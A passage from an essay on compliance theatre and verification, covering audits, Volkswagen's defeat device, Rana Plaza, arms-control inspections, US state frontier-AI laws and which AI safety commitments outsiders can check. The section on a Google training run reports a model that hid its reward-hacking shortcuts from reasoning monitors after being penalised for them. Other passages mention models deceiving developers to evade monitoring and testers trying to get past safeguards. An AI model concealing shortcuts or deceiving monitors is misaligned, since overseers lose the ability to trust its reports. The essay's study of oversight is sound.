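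Inspectors can rely on such clues only up to a point. A firm that pays its managers to keep injuries down may have an excellent injury rate and dangerous pipes, as BP did. Such a clue is more useful when nobody has been rewarded for improving it.

### What happens to inspectors' time

None of these studies measured whether enforcing visible rules takes an agency's time away from hidden hazards, and no other study appears to have measured it directly. The nearest evidence is the judgement of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City. CBS News reported the board's conclusion that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had "resulted in reduced attention" to rarer but catastrophic accidents. OSHA's enforcement director replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources where they were needed.

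Some evidence supports the investigators' view. OSHA had done only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. OSHA's way of choosing sites would also tend to overlook a refinery with a record low injury rate. Its main programme for planned inspections outside construction looked for workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, as Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* explains.

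But the investigators also thought that OSHA had too few inspectors qualified to enforce the process safety rule. If so, cancelling warehouse visits would not have produced more competent refinery inspections until the agency had trained or hired people to do them, and refineries would have received little attention even without the focus on injury rates. Records of how the qualified inspectors spent their time would show which explanation is right. The board's criticism holds if OSHA was sending them to warehouses, but if they were already spending their time on refineries, the shortage was to blame.

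Visible enforcement might even free up time. If one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections, an agency could publicise its large fines, make somewhat fewer routine visits and spend the time saved on chemical plants. Johnson's study doesn't cover whether OSHA did this.

Comparing offices with and without an online complaint form would come much closer to an answer, and it may not require an experiment. OSHA already records what prompted each inspection. A researcher could look for offices where complaints jumped for a reason unrelated to local chemical plants, such as a publicity campaign about warehouse work, and compare the number of process safety inspections there over the following year with the number in similar offices.

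## Why do firms produce proof of compliance instead of safety?

A refinery inspector cannot test hundreds of relief valves in an afternoon, but she can ask for the maintenance log. The log is good evidence as long as firms fill it in only after testing their valves. Once firms learn that inspectors will accept the log alone, they can engage in compliance theatre by filling it in without testing anything.

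### How a sign loses its meaning

Compliance theatre starts when a regulator cannot see something, such as whether the valves work, and accepts indirect evidence instead, such as a written testing programme. Firms learn what evidence is acceptable and supply it, and consultants sell it to firms that would rather not produce their own. In time, courts and agencies may treat the evidence itself as what the law requires.

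Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 plants test their valves properly and the other 40 are careless. At first, 54 of the careful plants and 8 of the careless ones have a written testing programme, so a plant with a programme has an 87 percent chance of being careful. The regulator notices this and starts fining plants that have no programme. Soon all 60 careful plants have one, but so do 36 of the careless ones. The number of plants with programmes has risen from 62 to 96, but valve testing has not improved. A plant with a programme now has only a 62.5 percent chance of being careful, compared with 60 percent for a plant picked at random.

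The programme stops being informative because a careless plant can produce one as easily as a careful plant can. Evidence of safety stays informative when it is hard to fake. If the inspector picks ten valves and watches a technician test them, a plant with working valves only spends an afternoon on the tests, but a plant with stuck valves has to repair them beforehand or get caught.

### Audits as ritual

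In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones. He argued that auditors often cannot judge the quality of a doctor's or teacher's work directly, so they examine the organisation's system for checking its own work, for example whether a procedure exists and whether somebody signed the form. Organisations then rearrange their work to leave records an auditor can check. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people whether or not the work improves.

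The book explains how such rituals could arise but gives little idea of how common they are. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses critics' complaints that he had concentrated on Britain and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning he chose cases where the problem had already appeared. Such cases cannot show how often auditing works. Critics also pointed out that he had no theory of what keeps these effects going.

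### When judges accept the sign

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without telling employers what procedures to adopt. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called these structures symbolic, because employers could use them to show attention to the law whether or not they changed how managers treated people. In her account, lawyers and judges gradually came to see the structures as proof of compliance, so employers' own ideas about compliance shaped the law that was supposed to govern them.

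*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It looked for "deference", meaning that a judge used a structure as evidence of fair treatment without seriously examining whether it worked. In one 1984 case, a hospital dismissed a man in what it called a reduction in force, although he was the only person to lose his job. The personnel director had told him that using the grievance procedure would be "useless". The appeals court still faulted him for not using it.

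Lower federal court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. They were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intentions, as Edelman's theory predicts.

The results of *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) imply that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. Structures the judge had examined and found adequate had only a slightly larger effect, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

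Written opinions cannot show whether deference led to the ruling or whether the judge cited the policy to justify a decision already made. But the pattern held when comparing opinions by the same judge, so it isn't just a result of employer-friendly judges deferring more. The study did not measure whether the employers had actually discriminated. It is good evidence that courts accept policies as signs of compliance without checking whether they work, but some of those policies may have worked well.

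### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, asked whether compliance programmes prevent misconduct. American law reduces penalties for companies whose programmes are "effective", and under the federal sentencing guidelines an offence does not by itself prove that the programme failed. Krawiec argued that the outward features of a good programme are "easily mimicked" and that courts struggle to judge whether a programme works. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore gain some legal protection from a programme that prevents nothing. Honest companies have to adopt the same features, since courts may treat them harshly if they don't.

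At the time, more than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code. When one researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they could not give specific examples of a code changing their behaviour. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none showed that such programmes deterred lawbreaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeat violations of workplace safety rules. The researchers suspected that some companies were using the programmes as cover, but a company already in trouble with regulators also has more reason to set one up.

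Three studies are too few to show that compliance programmes generally fail, but they support Krawiec's narrower complaint that the law was rewarding programmes without much evidence that they worked.

### Volkswagen's emissions test

American regulators relied on a laboratory test of a car's exhaust to approve it for sale. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the test from clues such as how little the steering wheel moved. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. There, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

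A West Virginia University centre discovered the gap while doing a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The council wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019). It awarded the centre about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board, and California's air regulator provided a laboratory for testing two of them on rollers.

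*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) called the test cars Vehicles A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The table compares each car's nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit.

| Car | In the laboratory | On five road routes |
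|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills |

Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually increases pollution, so the road results should if anything have been lower.

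These figures did not prove that anyone had cheated. Vehicle B met the limit while cruising on flat motorway, and even Vehicle C exceeded it on hills, so demanding driving could have explained some of the gap. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator found that repaired cars still polluted too much, and federal officials refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the software on September 3, 2015, nearly sixteen months after the university team submitted its report. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion fine.

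Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the test would involve, much as American counties know in advance which days their air monitors will run. The gap between its test results and its emissions on the road was easy to find once somebody measured the exhaust outside the official test.

### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed five garment factories. It collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The architect had designed it for shops and offices, and the owner had added upper floors without proper permission.

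At least two of the garment businesses in the building had been through social audits, which check matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and fire exits. Bureau Veritas, a French inspection company, audited New Wave for Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that owns the Joe Fresh clothing brand. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, audited Phantom Apparels against a code of conduct shared by a group of mainly European retailers and importers. Neither audit included an engineering inspection of the building.

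The auditors may have done what their clients paid for, so the audits were not necessarily just for show. But a shopper or retailer could take a passed audit to mean that a factory was safe. As with New York's bias audits, readers had to know what the auditor had left out, and the reports could obscure this. Campaigners later filed a complaint alleging that TÜV Rheinland's report had described the building's construction quality as good, although the company maintained that a social audit does not assess structural safety. Victims and their relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, where a court dismissed the case in 2017 and an appeal failed in 2018.

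Cracks appeared in the building the day before the collapse, and an engineer who saw them warned that it was unsafe. The next morning, a bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. An engineering inspection years earlier might have prevented the disaster, but by that morning the managers already had enough evidence to keep workers out.

### A training run at Google

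Signs can also become misleading without anyone wanting to deceive. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text to see whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the test that grades its work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

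*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a run with a penalty, in which the model mentioned shortcuts less often in its reasoning while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. Somebody reading only the reasoning would have thought that the model was behaving better. The penalty probably caused the drop, because in a similar run without it, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run was small and played no part in any production model, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

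### What paperwork can still do

Even a programme set up for appearances can have real effects. Krawiec accepts that most managers want to prevent violations and may use their compliance programmes to do it. A safety officer hired to impress regulators may also take the job seriously and so advocate for safety inside the firm.

Some compliance structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers appointed more women and minority managers when they had specific goals and were accountable for meeting them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Employers can adopt any of these for show, but a missed numerical goal is much easier to notice than a training session that taught nothing.

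Paperwork can also be used as evidence against the company that produced it. In a 1992 case against the supermarket chain Lucky Stores, a court let employees use as evidence remarks about gender stereotypes that managers had made at a company meeting on fair hiring and promotion. Krawiec reports that advisers have since encouraged companies to hold blander training sessions, in which managers avoid saying anything a plaintiff could use.

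A court can compare a written policy with the employer's conduct. In 1986 a woman sued Mississippi Power & Light after it refused to promote her, and the company pointed to its rule against employing relatives. She won after the court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway. In Krieger and colleagues' sample, judges who did examine employers' compliance structures rejected nearly as many as they approved, though they probably looked most closely where the employee had already found a flaw.

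Volkswagen's paperwork helped prosecutors in a similar way. To get its cars approved, the company had to tell regulators about any device that reduced the emission controls in normal driving. It left out the software that did this. The government could prove that offence from the company's own applications, without tracing harm to anyone who had breathed the exhaust.

### Telling theatre from imperfect compliance

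Every large company breaks some rules, so one violation doesn't show that its compliance programme is just for show. The best evidence comes from measuring how its products actually perform when the company isn't expecting it. A car that exceeds the emissions limit by 10 percent both in the laboratory and on the road is probably just slightly dirty. If a car passes easily in the laboratory but emits 35 times the limit on the road, the gap needs another explanation. Even then, an investigator should check whether harder driving conditions caused it, as they may have for Vehicle C on hills.

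Records that never show a failure are also suspicious. If 2 percent of a plant's relief valves are stuck, the chance that 195 in a row pass an honest test is only about 2 percent. A log that shows a few failures and the dates they were repaired is therefore more reassuring than a perfect one, although a firm that knows inspectors think this way can invent a few failures.

What a company does when complying becomes expensive also matters. A real safety programme sometimes delays a shipment or shuts down a production line. On the morning the cracked Rana Plaza building collapsed, the bank inside stayed closed but the factories opened.

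## Do lawmakers avoid rules they cannot check?

Volkswagen's engineers faked compliance with an existing legal limit. Lawmakers may leave other hidden hazards out of the law altogether because they don't expect to be able to prove violations. Arms control is a good place to look for evidence of this, since governments negotiating a treaty argue at length about what each side could detect.

### The nuclear test ban of 1963

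A country cannot secretly test a nuclear bomb in the open air, because radioactive debris drifts across borders and other countries can collect it. If the test is underground, outsiders may detect only a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. According to a history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), American officials thought that seismic signals alone could not identify the cause of a significant number of these tremors. They wanted the right to inspect a few suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year, which Soviet leaders called spying.

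The two sides negotiated for years over the number of visits. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in 1961, then offered two or three in December 1962. By then the United States was asking for eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes confusion over two informal talks, held without an interpreter, after which Soviet officials believed the Americans would accept two to four. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven.

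By July 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were only four or five inspection visits a year apart, but that month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ruled out even one. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). He was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because that avoided the issue of inspections. Negotiators finished that treaty in ten days.

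Even the Limited Test Ban Treaty's rule on underground tests followed what a neighbour could detect. A country could explode bombs underground as long as no radioactive debris turned up outside its borders, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department account. The table uses yearly counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

| Country | Open-air and underwater tests to 1963 | Underground tests to 1963 | Open-air and underwater tests from 1964 | Underground tests from 1964 |
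|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

Both countries obeyed the ban and carried out roughly twice as many tests after it as before. The Americans had already begun moving their tests underground, with 57 underground tests in 1962, so the treaty explains only part of their shift. The Soviet shift was much more abrupt.

The exemption for underground tests had other causes besides the difficulty of checking. The public mainly feared fallout, and the ban dealt with most of it. President Kennedy had also won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, so some of the people involved wanted the exemption whether or not such tests could be checked.

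Better detection did not bring agreement either. By 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that three inspections a year would reveal as much as seven would have in 1963. Khrushchev had once offered three, but the Soviet government now refused any. The American military chiefs also objected, arguing that small secret tests would go "undetected and unknown", so nobody would have grounds to request an inspection. Governments did not agree on a ban covering underground tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

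Kimball and Boese, two arms control specialists, think the 1963 treaty helped delay a full ban because it removed the most visible tests and so eased public pressure. That would be crowding out in politics rather than in an agency or a firm. Their view is plausible, but the Cold War might have delayed a full ban just as long without the treaty.

### A ban without inspections

Governments have also banned things they had no way to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional committee that Britain's draft included on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted it.

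At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus an island test site. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

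Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to shut the programme down. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised access to the military sites, but talks on how to inspect them collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Foreigners got into many of the civilian facilities because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to peaceful work.

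The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations. It may have accepted an unverifiable ban partly because it had little left to give up. The ban did not help other governments find the Soviet programme, but it made the programme a violation, which gave them grounds to demand its end once the defector had talked.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a government that intends to comply with an arms control agreement may still refuse more inspection, even when the other side fears cheating. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

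Their model has one country that might secretly build a weapon and another that wants to prevent it. In each period, an attempt to build the weapon succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other country detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country keeps to a deal if

R × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − c

where R is the reward for staying in the deal, G is what the weapon would gain it compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. The term in square brackets is the chance that a cheat loses the reward. This happens if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon, or if it fails and the other country detects it.

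Suppose R is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 50 and c is 1 (invented numbers). The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three, or at least 89 percent if the weapon is worth twice as much.

The level of inspection also has an upper limit. Suppose inspections that detect more than half of all attempts would reveal so many military secrets that the inspecting country would rather attack than keep the peace. In the first case, the two countries can still agree on inspections that detect between a third and a half of attempts. In the second case, no level of inspection satisfies both.

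Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how damaging this can be. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

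The great powers found it easier to limit battleships between the world wars because spies could watch a shipyard without permission. In the 1980s the United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead provided for a sensor at a missile factory to check whether each missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

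The biological weapons treaty fits this theory poorly, because the theory predicts no deal where neither spying nor inspection is good enough. It fits better if only deals that restrain both sides count, since the Soviet Union never complied. Coe and Vaynman also had to use records of the talks to judge how much each inspection would have exposed. They already knew how the talks had ended, which makes it easier to find the pattern they expected. Even so, the missile sensor is good evidence that better design can make a rule checkable.

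AI developers face a commercial version of the problem, because an outsider who examines a company's defences against hackers learns where they are weak. Coe and Vaynman suggest having a trusted third party report only whether the rules have been followed, which is roughly what an independent auditor does.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It contained many duties that the public could not have checked for itself, though independent auditors would have reviewed compliance. Developers of the most expensive AI models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists SB 1047's other requirements. Developers would have needed a safety protocol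 and a way to shut a model down before training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and a new state board would have overseen the industry.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also complained that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He did not argue that the state would be unable to check compliance.

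Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. The bill left developers to choose their own safeguards and describe them in public. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as proposed in July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | None |
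| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Publication | Safety protocol | Safety protocol and a report on each model | Safety framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | Left blank in the July 8 text | $1 million per violation |

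SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine would have started at about $10 million and reached $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. These fines were mainly for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, so a hidden failure discovered early could still have gone unpunished.

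### What SB 53 requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places most duties on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers only harm that arises in certain ways, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising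 its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this results in death or injury
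- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers.

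The July draft had a lower threshold for the first kind of incident, covering any unauthorised access to the weights, whether or not anyone got hurt. If thieves copied a model today and used it to attack a hospital next year, the draft would have required a report within 15 days of the company discovering the theft. The final law requires one only after the attack has injured someone. On this point, legislators did change the reporting trigger from a hidden early warning to visible harm.

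The fourth kind of incident is different because hardly anyone outside the company could know that a model had deceived the company. Lawmakers included it anyway, so they were not avoiding everything they couldn't check. They also required large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public never sees.

The duty to follow the framework also covers hidden conduct. If a company publishes a promise to test every model for a certain danger and secretly skips a test, it has broken the law. But companies write their own promises, and a violation is harder to catch if the company promised "appropriate" testing than if it promised 500 trials, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague. An early accusation against OpenAI has already depended on the wording of its framework.

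### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the act into line with SB 53. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

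Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. Large developers there must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

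### Retreat or first step?

One can read this history as lawmakers retreating to rules they can check. In both California and New York, a rule against unreasonably dangerous releases gave way to duties to report incidents and publish documents, which anyone can look for.

California's legislators removed independent audits along with the duty of care, which is a problem for this reading. A legislature worried about rules it could not check would want auditors, since they make hidden conduct easier to check. The Assembly committee had proposed delaying audits until 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, which suggests some practical doubts. But the abandoned provisions are most clearly alike in that they would have cost developers money or exposed them to lawsuits. Industry opposition and Newsom's fear of regulating too early explain the changes at least as well as the difficulty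 of proving violations does.

Lawmakers may instead start with disclosure because they don't yet know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, people may already have been hurt. So the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

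This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, though one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Verifying what companies disclose is harder. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it creates no inspectorate. If a company reports no incidents for a year, the state may not be able to tell whether the company had none or failed to look for them. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

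A long time can pass between a first step and the next. Kennedy called the 1963 treaty "an important first step", and the ban on underground tests took another 33 years to negotiate. Illinois moved much faster, adding audits little more than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. This shows that a legislature can go beyond disclosure. It doesn't show that disclosure supplied the evidence for doing so, and California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

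## Which frontier AI commitments can an outsider check?

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework enforceable, but only if somebody can tell when the developer departs from it. Developers have been making safety promises since 2023, both to governments and in their own documents. Anyone can check some of these promises online, but even an auditor with full access to the company could not tell whether others had been kept.

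### Where the promises come from

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments. Companies agreed to have staff and outside experts probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, study AI's effects on society and apply it to problems such as cancer. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

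In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of which had signed the White House list, made further promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds would not develop or release the model.

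Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are not surprising, because older industries had decades to develop these practices. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

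The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories send their full frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check a promise that the AI Office can.

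### Twelve commitments, sorted by who could check them

The table sorts twelve of these promises by the least access a person would need to check them.

| Who could check | Commitment | Where it appears | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from public documents | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Seoul commitments | Looking for it |
| Anyone, from public documents | Publish a report with each significant new model | White House | Comparing its date with the release date |
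| Anyone, from public documents | Reward outsiders who report flaws | White House | Reading the programme's terms |
| Anyone, by testing the product | Mark AI-generated images and sound | White House | Generating samples and looking for the marks |
| Anyone, by testing the product | Block dangerous requests | Company frameworks | Trying to get past the safeguards |
| Only people with inside access | Protect unreleased model weights | White House | Inspecting access controls and attempting a break-in |
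| Only people with inside access | Isolate models so they cannot copy out their own weights | EU code | Examining configurations and logs |
| Only people with inside access | Give testers enough time, usually at least 20 business days | EU code | Comparing the dates of access and release |
| Only people with inside access | Report serious incidents by a deadline | EU code | Finding out when staff learned of the incident |
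| Only people with inside access | Hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold | Seoul commitments | Reading test results and records of the decision |
| Nobody, reliably | Find the full extent of a model's capabilities | Company frameworks | Showing that no better method would reveal more |
| Nobody, reliably | Prevent a model from deceiving its testers | EU code | Showing that no deception went unnoticed |

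The easiest commitment to check is whether a company has published a framework. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the commitments in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had not published one in June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reported this in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Model reports are slightly harder to check, because someone has to decide which models need one. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company trailing the leaders might never have had to publish a report. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company can claim that a new model falls outside the promise, much as New York employers can decide that the hiring law doesn't apply to them.

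Marks on images belong with the product tests because anyone can generate a few hundred pictures and look for them. But some marks are invisible and only the developer's own tool can read them, so the White House commitment also asks companies to provide detection tools. If a developer keeps its tool private, these marks are almost impossible for outsiders to check.

Product tests are much better at proving that a safeguard has failed than at proving that it works. A single successful attempt to get bomb-making instructions proves that the safeguard can fail. But if a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and the model refuses every time, the true rate at which attempts succeed could still be 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate would refuse all 1,000 about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. Real attackers may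 also use tricks that the tester never thought of.

### Hard cases behind the company's doors

A customer cannot tell whether a thief has copied a model's weights, because the model works the same either way. An auditor with inside access can check who has access to the weights, whether the company knows where every copy is, and whether copying the weights to an unapproved device sets off an alert. The EU code includes all three safeguards. An auditor can therefore establish whether the company follows its security practices, but may not be able to establish whether the weights have been stolen, because a skilled thief may leave no trace.

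Testing time is easier to establish because the company and any outside evaluators it hired have records of when testers received the model. A confidentiality agreement may stop the evaluators from disclosing this, but journalists sometimes find out. After four developers agreed in 2023 to let governments test models before release, Politico reported that three had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Readers could not have learned this from the companies' products.

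The code also requires signatories to tell the AI Office what access and resources the evaluators had. But it gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most tests, so a company that allowed ten could argue that its case was different.

Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten days. An outsider may see the harm but will rarely know when the company's staff connected it to the model.

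The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the hardest of the twelve to classify. An auditor could in principle compare the test results with the threshold and see whether the company released the model anyway. The Seoul commitments say it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. With wording this vague, an auditor could read every email about a release and still not know whether the company had broken its promise. The company must write a threshold that somebody can apply before this commitment can be grouped with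 those that are checkable with inside access.

### Why full access still leaves some questions open

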